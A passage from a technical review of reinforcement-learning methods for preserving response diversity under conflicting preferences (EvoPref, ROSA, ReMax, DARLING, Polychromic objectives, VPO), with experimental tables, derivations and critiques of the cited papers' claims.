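Guo and colleagues compared EvoPref with DPO and with ORPO, a related method that trains on recorded choices without a reference model. They also tested other evolutionary methods, one of which (CMA-ES) optimised a single weighted sum of the three scores. They gave every method 48 GPU-hours. Coverage is the share of 50 groups of prompts on which accuracy exceeded 60%, and the collapse rate is the share of prompts for which the responses' templates were more than 90% similar. The figures are medians over 30 runs.

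| Method | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Coverage | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPref | 0.297 | 82.5% | 11.0% |
| EvoPref without blending | 0.313 | 79.0% | not given |
| EvoPref without the archive | 0.343 | 71.2% | not given |
| EvoPref without the crowding rule | 0.352 | 70.0% | not given |
| SMS-EMOA, selection by hypervolume | 0.327 | 78.2% | 14.1% |
| MOEA/D, many weightings | 0.342 | 76.9% | 15.5% |
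| CMA-ES, one weighted sum | 0.361 | 72.5% | 18.1% |
| ORPO | 0.389 | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| DPO | 0.414 | 67.1% | 23.3% |
| Random search | 0.379 | 68.8% | not given |

EvoPref did best on all three measures, and its accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of preferences, was slightly above ORPO's (75.5% versus 75.0%). However, coverage measures how many kinds of prompt a system handles well. A model could reach 100% coverage by giving one good answer to each prompt and repeating it every time. Self-BLEU and the collapse rate come closer to measuring variety.

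Without the crowding rule, which favours unusual candidates, EvoPref's coverage fell to 70.0%, the same as ORPO's, even though it still had three objectives, a population and an archive. CMA-ES, which used a single weighted sum, did better. Having several objectives therefore gave no advantage in coverage without the crowding rule. This agrees with a theoretical result that Guo and colleagues cite, in which algorithms that rely only on dominance need exponential time on a test problem that NSGA-II solves in quadratic time. When no candidate dominates another, an algorithm that selects only by dominance can lose some of them by chance.

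The competing signals still matter despite the ablation, because crowding distance is measured between scores and so needs signals on which candidates differ in more than overall quality. Without the rule, wording was also still more varied than ORPO's, with a Self-BLEU of 0.352, or about 40% of EvoPref's full gain. But CMA-ES achieved about 30% of that gain with one objective. Even random search had a lower Self-BLEU than ORPO, perhaps because small random changes leave the original model mostly intact. The comparison omits the untrained Mistral model, so it is unclear whether EvoPref added variety or lost less of it.

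The methods also learned from different signals, which could explain some of the gap between them. ORPO and DPO trained on recorded choices from HH-RLHF, while EvoPref optimised three automatic scores.

### Over 100 models compared with one

At the end of a run, EvoPref's archive held 187 adapters on average, while DPO, ORPO and CMA-ES each produced one model. The comparison of variety therefore depends on which adapters generated EvoPref's responses. If each response came from a randomly chosen adapter in the archive, only about one pair of responses in 187 would come from the same adapter. Self-BLEU would then measure almost entirely the differences between adapters, and pooling answers from many separately trained DPO models could produce a similar gain.

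The researchers never state whether they pooled responses, but several passages suggest they did. They define coverage for a set of solutions in the theoretical section, and in the discussion they attribute EvoPref's variety to "different archive members" that specialise in concise, cautious or balanced answers. They also tested a single adapter chosen for safety. It gave safe responses to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, but they reported no Self-BLEU or collapse rate for it.

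Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), describes another version of EvoPref, based on Llama-3-8B, in which 28 adapters together cover 81.7% of a grid of 75 kinds of behaviour. Coverage there is clearly measured for the whole set, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the Mistral experiment also pooled coverage across its set.

The coverage figures raise a further doubt. With 50 groups of prompts, coverage in one evaluation can only be a multiple of 2%, and the median of 30 runs can only be a multiple of 1%. Values such as DPO's 67.1% must therefore involve additional averaging that the paper does not explain.

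Nor does the theory confirm the measured coverage. Guo and colleagues estimate the expected share of preference modes that the archive covers as at least

1 − exp(−μT/(g^m · c)),

with μ = 32 adapters, T = 50 generations, g^m = 1,000 cells and about c = 4 cells per mode. They put the result at about 80%, close to the observed coverage. These values actually give 33%, and the formula reaches 80% only if one leaves out c.

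A fair test of spread within a prompt would draw many responses to the same prompt from one adapter and compare them with as many from a model trained with ORPO. A second test could measure spread across settings by comparing the whole archive with an equally large family of models trained on different weightings.

### Who chooses the model

A family of models is useful only if its members behave differently, which requires conflicting preference signals. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained families of MODPO models on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness favoured different responses in only 2.7% of pairs, and every weighting improved both, so one model could serve everyone. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and in the main experiment no weighting improved both.

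The family must also contain a model near the balance a user wants. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez trained models at six weightings and tried to match models trained directly at weightings in between. Picking the nearest of the six left an average gap of 1.69 in the reward models' scores. Averaging the parameters of the two nearest reduced the gap to 1.14, although picking the nearest model was slightly better on helpfulness alone. Neighbouring models make similar trade-offs, so averaging them loses less than averaging two models that each specialize in one preference. The results come from one training run per weighting and one response per prompt.

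If each user chooses one model and keeps it, the variety exists only between users, as with a preference-conditioned model. Guo's thesis proposes choosing an adapter based on the user's profile or with an automatic router. This has the same effect if the choice depends only on the user and the prompt. To give one person both A and B, the developer must pick a model at random for each request or show answers from several models side by side. Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see.

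People may also choose the same models. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites a count of 156,438 public adapter repositories in which the top 10% received 94.2% of downloads. Those adapters serve many purposes, and downloads are not the same as use. But if users were spread as unevenly across preference models, most people would still read answers from only a few, even if a company offered hundreds.

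## ROSA: rewarding a set of responses under randomly drawn reward functions

A family of models can keep answers A and B distinct, but a user who wants both has to use several models. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed ROSA (June 2026), a method for training a single model to give both answers to the same prompt. ROSA samples several responses to a prompt that contains no preference vector, draws a reward function at random, and gives the set the highest score that any of its responses earns under that function.

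In the running example, a set with one brief and one exhaustive answer scores 1 whichever signal is drawn. Two brief answers score 1 on half the draws and 0 on the other half, averaging 0.5. Two copies of the compromise, C, always score 0.6.

### The objective and the training step

ROSA maximises

average of max(r(y₁), r(y₂), …, r(y_n)),

where the policy writes the n responses independently and r is a reward function drawn from a distribution ρ. The probability of drawing reward function k is its weight, α_k. For each prompt, a training step works as follows:

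1. The policy writes n responses.
2. Every reward function scores every response. If there are too many functions, a random sample of them is enough.
3. For each response and each function, the algorithm computes how much lower the set's best score would be without that response.
4. It averages these differences over the reward functions, using the weights α_k. The result is the response's credit.
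5. It raises the log-probability of each response in proportion to its credit.

In symbols, the credit for response i is

A_i = Σ_k α_k · (max over all j of r_k(y_j) − max over j ≠ i of r_k(y_j)),

and the update follows the sum of A_i · ∇log π(y_i). The subtracted term doesn't depend on response i, so it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without biasing it.

Suppose a group contains one each of A, B and C, and the two signals have equal weight. Without A, the best score on signal 1 would fall from 1 to 0.6, so A's credit is half of that drop, or 0.2. B's credit is also 0.2, and C's is zero because C doesn't have the best score on either signal. ROSA therefore favours A and B in this group, whereas GRPO on the summed scores favoured C. In a group of A, A and B, only B gets credit, because removing one copy of A leaves the other.

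### Why it takes both several reward functions and several samples

When a set contains one response, its best score is that response's score. The objective is then the average reward under the average reward function, which is the weighted sum again, so C scores highest. The same happens with larger sets if the algorithm uses each set's mean score instead of its best.

Sampling several responses under a single reward function doesn't produce a lasting mixture either. If one response earns 1 and the rest earn 0, and a policy gives that response with probability p, the expected best score of n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is highest at p = 1. With several reward functions, a second copy of A still adds nothing for readers who like A, but a first copy of B adds a lot for the others, so the optimal policy can be a mixture.

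A model could satisfy the max-min objective by answering A to some prompts and B to others. ROSA compares responses to the same prompt, so its reward depends partly on the spread within a prompt. The arbitrary offset of a reward model's scores also doesn't affect ROSA, because adding a constant to every score on one signal raises both terms in the credit formula equally.

The scale of the scores matters, because doubling every score on signal 2 has the same effect as doubling that signal's weight. With two samples per set, the best policy would then give B 57% of the time and A 25%.

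### ReMax, a forerunner from research on exploration

ROSA's objective has a precedent in ReMax, which also scores a policy by the best of several attempts under an uncertain reward. For a single decision, ReMax is the same as ROSA with the maximum. ReMax first appeared in a 2022 preprint, and Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*.

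The paper's first example has two options. The second has a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and otherwise the first has a reward of 1. With one attempt, the best policy always chooses the second option. With two or more attempts, repeating an option adds nothing, so the best policy mixes them.

Nishimori and colleagues wanted agents to explore without an explicit exploration bonus. As their agents gain experience, the uncertainty about which action is best disappears, and the policy settles on that action. Conflicting preferences don't disappear with more data, so the mixture of responses under ROSA is meant to last. The ReMax experiments used simple video games and a survival game rather than language models. In the simpler games, the agents outscored a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus and kept a higher entropy.

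Scoring a policy by the best of several attempts can also slow the loss of variety when the reward function is fixed. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) analyses a policy that draws its actions from a bell curve. With one attempt, training always narrows the curve under certain assumptions about the reward. With two or more, training can widen a narrow curve that is not yet centred on the best action, because occasional lucky draws raise the best score.

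Another of Nishimori's examples shows that a best-of-n objective favours options with a small chance of a high reward, which makes sense only if someone will pick the best attempt afterwards. One option always gives a reward of 2, while the other gives 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. With two attempts, the best policy under this objective chooses the second option 31% of the time, which lowers the average reward per attempt from 2 to 1.69.

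### How n determines a minority's share

GX-Chen and Anand's team worked out the optimal mixture for a simple case with no KL penalty. Each reward function gives 1 to a single response and 0 to all others, and no two functions reward the same response. If m such functions are equally likely, the only optimal policy gives each of the m rewarded responses with probability 1/m, for any n of at least 2 (Proposition 3.2).

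Proposition 4.2 extends this to unequal weights. If p_i is the probability of the response that function i rewards, the objective becomes

Σ_i α_i · (1 − (1 − p_i)^n).

A small increase in p_i adds n · α_i · (1 − p_i)^(n−1). At the optimum, this must be the same for every response the policy uses, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would raise the total. Solving for the probabilities gives

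p_i = 1 − (k − 1) · α_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_j α_j^(−1/(n−1)).

The sum runs over the k reward functions with the largest weights, where k is the largest number for which every p_i is positive. The policy never gives the responses that the remaining functions reward.

| Weights of the reward functions | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 | 60 / 40 | 57 / 43 | 54 / 46 |
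| 50 / 30 / 20 | 61 / 35 / 3 | 48 / 33 / 18 | 44 / 33 / 23 | 40 / 33 / 27 |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 67 / 33 / 0 | 59 / 41 / 0 | 51 / 38 / 11 | 44 / 36 / 20 |

With two reward functions and n = 2, each response's share equals its function's weight. A 70–30 split stays 70–30, whereas a pooled reward model at β = 0.1 raised the majority's share to 99.98%. This proportionality holds only with two functions. With three, a function with a tenth of the weight gets no responses at n = 2 or 3, and a share twice its weight at n = 6. As n grows, the shares become equal whatever the weights.

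The developer's choice of n is therefore a choice about minorities as well as a technical one. A large n also slows training, because a set usually already contains a good response for every function, so most credits are zero and the model has little to learn from. GX-Chen and Anand's team suggest replacing the maximum with a softmax, an average that gives higher scores more weight, so that extra good responses still earn some credit. They prove that, with this change, the equal mixture remains optimal for equally weighted functions of the simple kind above.

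The assumption of one best response per function is unrealistic for language, because many brief answers would usually please a reader who wants brevity. In that case, ROSA determines how often the policy gives a brief answer, but not which of the equally good ones it gives. A model could satisfy two signals with two memorised answers, so the number of signals that really differ limits how much variety the objective requires.

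### The compromise response and the cost in reward

In the running example, C scores 0.6 on both signals, so the propositions don't apply directly. The best policy gives A and B equally often, by symmetry. If each has probability p, the expected best score is

1 − 0.4 · (1 − p)^n − 0.6 · p^n.

For n = 2, this is highest at p = 0.4, so the policy gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The table also shows the average rating that a reader with one of the two preferences would give to a single response and to the best of n responses.

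| Samples per set | A | B | C | Average score of one response | Average best score of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 48% | 48% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.98 |

C is useful when the policy has few attempts, because it protects against two responses that both suit the wrong reader. With more attempts, that risk shrinks, and so does C's share of the responses. A better compromise would keep a larger share. If C scored 0.9 on both signals, it would make up 80% of the responses at n = 2 and 22% at n = 6.

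ROSA's diversity can reduce expected reward, although GX-Chen and Anand's team say that it doesn't. Their claim is true under Proposition 3.2, where every rewarded response has the same average reward, so the policy can mix them freely. In the table, however, a reader who sees only one response is worse off than with a model that always answers C. When the weights are unequal, mixing responses lowers expected reward even without a compromise response. With weights of 70 and 30, always giving the majority's response earns 0.70 on average, while the optimal mixture for n = 2 earns 0.58. If the better of two responses is counted, the mixture earns 0.79 on average and the majority's response still earns 0.70.

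ROSA suits products that show several drafts, or systems that generate many candidates and test them. In a chat window that shows one reply, diversity lowers the expected reward of that reply unless the good responses score equally well.

When scores are graded, the softmax version can also have a different optimum from the maximum version. With n = 2 and the ordinary softmax, the best policy in the running example gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. The choice between them therefore affects which responses the model learns to give, as well as how quickly it learns.

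### Exactly opposed rewards

Two exactly opposite signals cancel out in an equally weighted sum. GX-Chen and Anand's team tested this case with a small transformer, trained from scratch, that took three integers as a prompt and generated five more. One reward function gave +1 if all five had the same parity as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five had the opposite parity, and 0 if they were mixed. The other function gave the same scores with the signs reversed.

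Training used 512 prompts with 16 samples each, and testing used 512 new prompts with 512 samples each. Ordinary policy gradient learned nothing, and its pass@k curve matched the untrained model's. Multiplying the summed reward by a diversity bonus didn't help, because the summed reward was always zero. With either version of ROSA, about half of the single samples satisfied a given rule, and larger sets of samples contained both kinds of answer.

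This is the clearest evidence in the paper that conflicting signals can create variety within a prompt. An untrained model that picked odd and even numbers at random would satisfy a given rule only about once in 32 attempts, so the trained model had learned both rules rather than just keeping its initial randomness. But equal weights are the worst case for the ordinary method, because neither rule earns a higher reward than the other. With weights of 60 and 40, the ordinary method would have learned only the favoured rule, while ROSA's optimum at n = 2 would be a 60–40 mixture.

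### Four preferences about length

The team next fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. They used four equally weighted reward functions. Each gave a reward of 1 to a correct answer within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 40,000. The model wrote eight responses per problem, with a weak KL penalty of 0.001.

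On 500 test problems, the model trained by ordinary policy gradient mostly wrote solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters. The ROSA model wrote solutions in all four length ranges, and its chance of getting at least one correct answer in k samples was no lower. This fits the theory, because every correct answer satisfies exactly one of the four reward functions and has the same average reward, so varying the length doesn't lower that average.

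The ordinary objective doesn't favour any length here, so the mix of lengths depends on the reference model and the training process. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains why training might not preserve the initial mix. It describes an idealised model without a KL penalty, in which the policy has a separate parameter for each kind of solution. Common kinds are sampled more, so they are reinforced more often. If one kind of correct solution starts out even slightly more probable than the others, its probability eventually approaches 1, even though the rewards are equal. ROSA counteracts this by giving more credit to whichever length the set lacks.

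The extra variety isn't necessarily useful. The team printed a short and a long response to a problem asking for the value of (1+2i)6 − 3i. The short one solves it in two steps and 196 characters. The long one uses the same method, but the model satisfied the preference for length by padding it to 4,245 characters, working through those steps four times and adding several lists of facts about complex numbers. Getting more varied methods would require a signal that distinguishes between methods.

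### Uncertain rewards and mistaken judges

So far the reward functions have stood for different tastes. GX-Chen and Anand's team also use them to represent doubt about a single true reward. They first drew six curves on a plane, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Each curve had its own reward function, whose score was highest on the curve and fell with distance from it. Given a horizontal position, a small network had to choose a height. The curves met in some places and were far apart in others.

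Ordinary policy gradient with a weak entropy bonus settled on the functions with the most weight. A strong entropy bonus covered more curves but also put probability on heights with low reward under every function. ROSA covered all the curves, and the team reports that it did so in proportion to the curves' weights. However, for the eight samples per set that they used, their formula gives a somewhat flatter distribution where the curves are well separated, with shares of about 25%, 20%, 20%, 12%, 12% and 12%.

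To test ROSA on language models, the team gave each MATH problem eight judges, each of which gave 1 to any response that matched its target answer. Six, three or one of the eight had the correct target, and the model couldn't tell which. Gemma 2B was less affected by the wrong judges when trained with ROSA than when trained with ordinary policy gradient or either of two cautious ways of combining judges. The team also tested models trained with the noisy judges on AIME 2025, a set of harder competition problems not used in training, and ROSA had a higher pass@k there too.

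The cautious methods were weak baselines in this setting. One rewards a response by its lowest score from any judge. When two judges have different targets, no response can satisfy both, so every response gets zero. The other subtracts the standard deviation of the eight scores from their mean. If three of the judges are right, the correct answer has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so its reward is −0.11. An answer that no judge accepts gets 0, a higher reward than the correct answer gets.

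The comparison with ordinary policy gradient is more informative, but ROSA's theory doesn't explain the result. Suppose six judges are right and the other two each pick a different wrong answer. The correct answer has the highest average reward, so the optimal policy under ordinary policy gradient always gives it. With eight samples per set, ROSA's formula gives the correct answer 44% of the time and each wrong answer 28%, because it treats the mistaken judges' choices as minority preferences that the set should also satisfy.

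A likely explanation is that a model can't predict arbitrary wrong targets from the problem, so across many problems it learns to satisfy the judges who are right. This protection would fail if the judges' errors followed a pattern. For example, if two of eight judges always preferred flattering answers, ROSA would reward the model for producing some flattery on every prompt. The same difficulty arose with split votes among human raters.

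### Entropy and diversity bonuses

Developers can also encourage variety without competing signals, by adding a bonus for it to a single reward. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability across responses, regardless of their quality. Suppose the running example had a fourth response that scores zero on both signals. With equal weights on the signals, an entropy bonus of weight 1 and no other penalty, the policy would give this response 16% of the time, whereas ROSA would never give it.

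Other bonuses reward a response for differing from the rest of its group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced the best-known example, DARLING. A classifier decides which responses to a prompt mean the same thing, and each response's reward becomes

quality × (share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning).

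GX-Chen and Anand's team object that this product ranks policies wrongly. Suppose only one answer is correct, and the policy gives it with probability a. The expected product is then a · (1 − a), which is highest at a = 0.5 and zero for a policy that is always right. They also point out that the usual training step is biased, because it ignores how changing one response's probability affects the bonuses of the others.

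These two faults partly cancel out. DARLING's training step treats the bonus as a fixed part of each response's score. The correct answer then scores 1 − a and a wrong one scores 0, so training raises a until the model is always right. With two correct answers, the model settles at giving each one 50% of the time. The objection therefore applies more to the product as an objective than to DARLING as Li and colleagues ran it.

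*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which has a similar effect but uses a single reward. It divides each response's reward by the response's probability. Without a penalty, the policy ends up giving each response with probability proportional to its reward. The table compares the policies these methods end up with in the running example, assuming the classifier treats A, B and C as different.

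| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum, β = 0.1 | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| DARLING's bonus on the equally weighted sum | 29% | 29% | 41% |
| Inverse probability scaling on the equally weighted sum | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| ROSA with the maximum, n = 2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| ROSA with the softmax, n = 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

All five policies are mixtures, but the methods that start from a sum give the compromise most often, while ROSA most often gives the groups' favourites. If the single reward comes from signal 1 alone, DARLING ends up giving A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%, and never gives B. A bonus can spread probability among responses that its single reward scores highly, but not to a response that only other readers value.

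### Bonuses for whole sets

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) scores a whole set by its average reward multiplied by its diversity. Every member gets the same credit, whereas ROSA gives credit only to members whose removal would lower the set's score. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scales the idea up to language models, using another model to group the responses by reasoning strategy.

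GX-Chen and Anand's team show that the optimum of such an objective can include wrong answers. For example, a question might have two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong answer, C. If each set has four answers and diversity is the number of distinct answers divided by four, the set A, A, B, B scores 0.5, which is its average reward of 1 multiplied by its diversity of 0.5. Replacing one B with C lowers the average reward to 0.75 but raises the diversity to 0.75, so the score rises to 0.56.

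Orney and colleagues see an advantage in the fact that failed attempts can earn credit. A model that tries a new approach to a programming problem may fail several times before the approach works, and ordinary training would discourage the model from trying it again. On mathematics benchmarks, Poly-EPO raised pass@k by up to 20%. ROSA gives a response credit only if it improves on the set's best score under some reward function, so ROSA helps less with strategies that the model has not yet mastered.

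### Evidence from open-ended requests

Unlike ROSA, DARLING has evidence from ordinary requests. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, with one reward model for quality. They measured quality by win rates on AlpacaEval, a general test of instruction following, and by an Elo rating for creative writing. They measured variety by counting how many responses to the same prompt differed in meaning.

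| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Creative writing rating | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before training | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, before training | 44.6% | 737 | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B, GRPO | 73.3% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

GRPO removed more than half of the smaller model's variety, while DARLING kept all of it and scored higher on quality. Part of the quality gain came from not dividing by the group's standard deviation, since dropping that step from GRPO raised its win rate to 52.6%. That change alone raised GRPO's variety only to 2.28, and adding the bonus while keeping the division raised it to 3.35. DARLING needed both changes to reach 5.49.

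The bonus also helped on mathematics. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 26.9% on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and 61.0% with 128 attempts, compared with 53.4%. So a diversity bonus doesn't always reduce performance, though GX-Chen and Anand's team suggest it often does. They also warn that a bonus needs careful tuning if it is added to the reward instead of multiplied by it. In Li's test, adding the two standardised scores kept nearly as much variety, with 5.23 distinct responses and a win rate of 53.2%, but the test covered only one setting.

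Their concern about unreliable measures of diversity has more support. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word phrases, the Qwen model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt fell slightly below GRPO's. ROSA needs no measure of diversity, but a poor choice of reward functions can cause the same problem, as the padded solution to the MATH problem shows.

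In one of Li's examples, the user asks for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet and tells the model not to explain its choice. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered Amazon all four times. After training with DARLING, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy, but explained its choice each time.

GX-Chen and Anand's team ran no comparable test. They constructed all the conflicts from parity rules, ranges of length, curves on a plane and judges with wrong answers. They used no human preference data and no open-ended writing. They compared only one trained model with a diversity bonus, the one whose rewards always cancelled. A direct comparison would start with reward models for groups of readers who actually disagree. One copy of a model would train with ROSA on the groups' separate scores, and another would train with DARLING on the average. Readers from each group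 could then rate a single response from each model and the best of several.

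## Vector Policy Optimization: several answers in one output, scored under random weightings

ROSA draws each answer in a set independently, so the model can't see the other answers while it writes one. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, has the model write several answers one after another in a single output. The model can see its earlier answers, so it can follow a brief one with an exhaustive one. VPO scores each list by its best answer under each of many randomly drawn weightings of the preference signals, then averages those scores. In their June paper on ROSA, GX-Chen and colleagues describe VPO as concurrent work.

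### Earlier work on lists of answers

The list format comes from Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They had Qwen3-8B reason once and then give three different answers. The reward was the number of correct answers in the list, plus an extra reward for avoiding repeats. Across 30 answers to each of 5,000 medical cases, the model trained on lists gave about eight distinct diagnoses per case, compared with four from a model trained to give one answer. Its first diagnosis was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model. On short programming tasks, however, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%.

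A single fixed reward can therefore produce variety if a checker accepts several answers to a question and repeated answers earn nothing. That variety can be shallow. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax differed. In one example they printed, two of the three programs solve the task the same way, by converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths.

Adding up the scores in a list also favours compromise responses. With equal weights in the running example, A and B score 0.5 each and C scores 0.6, so a list of C and A totals 1.1, while a list of A and B totals 1.0. A list of two differently worded versions of C would total 1.2.

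### The training step

VPO gives a list S the reward

R(S) = average over w of max(w · r(y) for y in S),

where r(y) is the reward vector of answer y, w is a preference vector, and w · r(y) is the weighted sum of the scores. In the main experiments, a training step works as follows:

1. The model writes eight outputs for a prompt, each with some reasoning followed by three answers.
2. The reward functions score every answer on every signal.
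3. The algorithm draws 100 preference vectors from a Dirichlet distribution that makes all weightings equally likely.
4. Under each preference vector, it finds the best answer in each list. It averages these best scores to get R(S).
5. GRPO compares the eight values of R(S) and makes the outputs with above-average values more likely.

Vector Policy Optimization scores all eight lists under the same 100 preference vectors, which keeps the comparison between them fair. It assigns credit more coarsely than ROSA, because every word of an output gets the same advantage. If a list contains A, A and B, training reinforces the second A as much as B. The model can learn to avoid the repeat only by comparison with other lists that have a more useful answer in its place.

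The number of preference vectors matters only when it is very small. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues retrained a model on MuSiQue, a reading-comprehension test, with 1, 4, 16 and 100 vectors. The best score among 30 answers was 0.688 with one vector and between 0.860 and 0.864 with four or more. Using more vectors adds almost no computation, since the reward functions score each answer only once.

### The running example and Proposition 1

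Let w be the weight on signal 1, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A then scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C always scores 0.6.

| List | R(S) |
|---|---|
| A | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 |
| C, C | 0.60 |
| A, C | 0.68 |
| A, B | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | 0.76 |

A model that can give only one answer should give C, since this case is the same as optimizing the weighted sum. With two answers, the best list is A and B, because one of them always scores at least 0.5 and often much more. With three, the model can add C, which scores highest when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding C raises the average best score by only 0.01, because A or B scores nearly as well in that range.

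A better compromise would replace one of the favourites in the two-answer list. If C scored c on both signals, the list A, C would earn (1 + c²)/2, which exceeds 0.75 once c is above about 0.71. A three-answer list has room for both favourites and C, whatever C scores.

Writing the answers in sequence helps because the model can coordinate them. If a model had to draw two answers independently and the same R(S) scored the pair, its best strategy would be to give A and B about 30% of the time each and C 41%, which earns 0.65 on average. Many of its pairs would contain the same answer twice or two answers that suit the same reader. A model that writes A and then B earns 0.75 every time.

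Proposition 1 in the VPO paper essentially shows that, if the list is long enough, R(S) is highest when the list contains every supported response, meaning every response that wins under some range of weightings. For any one weighting, no list can score higher than the best possible response, so R(S) cannot exceed the average of those best scores. A list that contains every supported response reaches this limit. If one is missing, the list scores below the best over the range of weightings where that response wins. This range has a positive chance of being drawn, so the average falls below the limit.

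The proposition does not cover compromises that no weighted sum ranks first. For example, adding an answer C that scored 0.45 on both signals would leave R(S) at 0.75. But a reader who needs some brevity and some detail might prefer C to A and B, each of which scores zero on one signal.

### Variety inside the list and between lists

R(S) is a single number for each list, so the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to lists as it did to single responses. Suppose the reference model writes all nine ordered lists of two answers equally often. At β = 0.1, the trained model would write a list with both A and B 46% of the time. At β = 0.001, the strength Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used, it would do so almost every time.

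The order of the two answers doesn't affect the reward, so in theory training leaves it as it was in the reference model. If the reference model nearly always starts with the brief answer, the trained model will too, and a user who reads only the first answer will keep seeing the brief one. Competing signals preserve variety within each list here, but the model can still produce the same list every time.

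The measurements on MuSiQue are consistent with this. The team collected ten lists of three answers per question and counted two answers as distinct if their reward vectors differed. The model gave more than one distinct answer in 85.3% of the lists, but all ten lists together contained only 3.33 distinct answers on average, barely more than the three that fit in one list. This count is a lower bound on variety, since answers with the same reward vector may still differ in content, but it suggests that asking the model again adds little to the first list.

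### MuSiQue: random weights, several answers, or both

Unlike ordinary training, VPO has the model write several answers in one output and scores them under random weightings. To find out which of these two changes matters, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compared VPO with methods that make only one of them.

On MuSiQue, the model reads 20 paragraphs and must combine facts from two to four of them to answer a question. It gets up to four scores for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B and tested it on 300 questions. They measured best@k under fixed weights that count the answer three times as much as any one citation, the same weights used in ordinary GRPO training. They computed reward-space diversity over the 30 answers to each question.

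| Training | Answers per output | Weights | best@3 | best@30 | Reward-space diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | none | 0.310 | 0.423 | 0.634 |
| None | 3 | none | 0.402 | 0.506 | 0.855 |
| GRPO | 1 | fixed | 0.711 | 0.728 | 0.054 |
| GRPO | 1 | random | 0.712 | 0.728 | 0.061 |
| Max@k | 1 | fixed | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.175 |
| Multi-RLVR | 3 | fixed | 0.599 | 0.633 | 0.814 |
| VPO | 3 | random | 0.742 | 0.832 | 0.587 |

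The model trained with random weights alone had the same best@30 as ordinary GRPO and nearly the same low diversity. This was expected, because the policy doesn't receive the weights as input.

Producing several answers under a fixed reward did not help either. Multi-RLVR, the baseline based on Puri's method, scored below ordinary GRPO even with 30 answers. VPO had the highest best@30, and both its answers and its citations were better. Its best answer out of 30 had an average overlap of 0.678 with the correct answer (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.447 for GRPO.

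The combination of lists and random weights may not account for the whole gain, because VPO also scores lists differently. Puri's reward adds up the scores in a list, while VPO counts only the best answer under each weighting. Max@k training also counts only the best of several answers, but it draws them independently and keeps the weights fixed. It achieved about 70% of VPO's gain over GRPO in best@30. No model in the comparison writes lists and earns the score of its best answer under fixed weights, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 30% comes from the random weights.

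The case for random weights is stronger on diversity, where Max@k reached only 0.175, but Multi-RLVR's high figure shows that this measure should be interpreted carefully. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that Multi-RLVR's diversity was lower than VPO's throughout training on MuSiQue but higher in the final test. The test scores any answer the software can't read as zero on every signal, which makes failed answers look very different from successful ones. This may explain why a model with poor scores appeared so diverse.

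VPO had a smaller lead, or none, on the other tasks with naturally occurring scores. EUREQA asks a model to identify five linked people, places or works from a description of their relations. Its best@30 was 0.279 for VPO, 0.267 for Multi-RLVR and 0.236 for GRPO, so most of the gain over GRPO came with the list format. On ToolRL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, Max@k scored slightly higher than VPO (0.954 compared with 0.952).

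### More computation or a higher temperature

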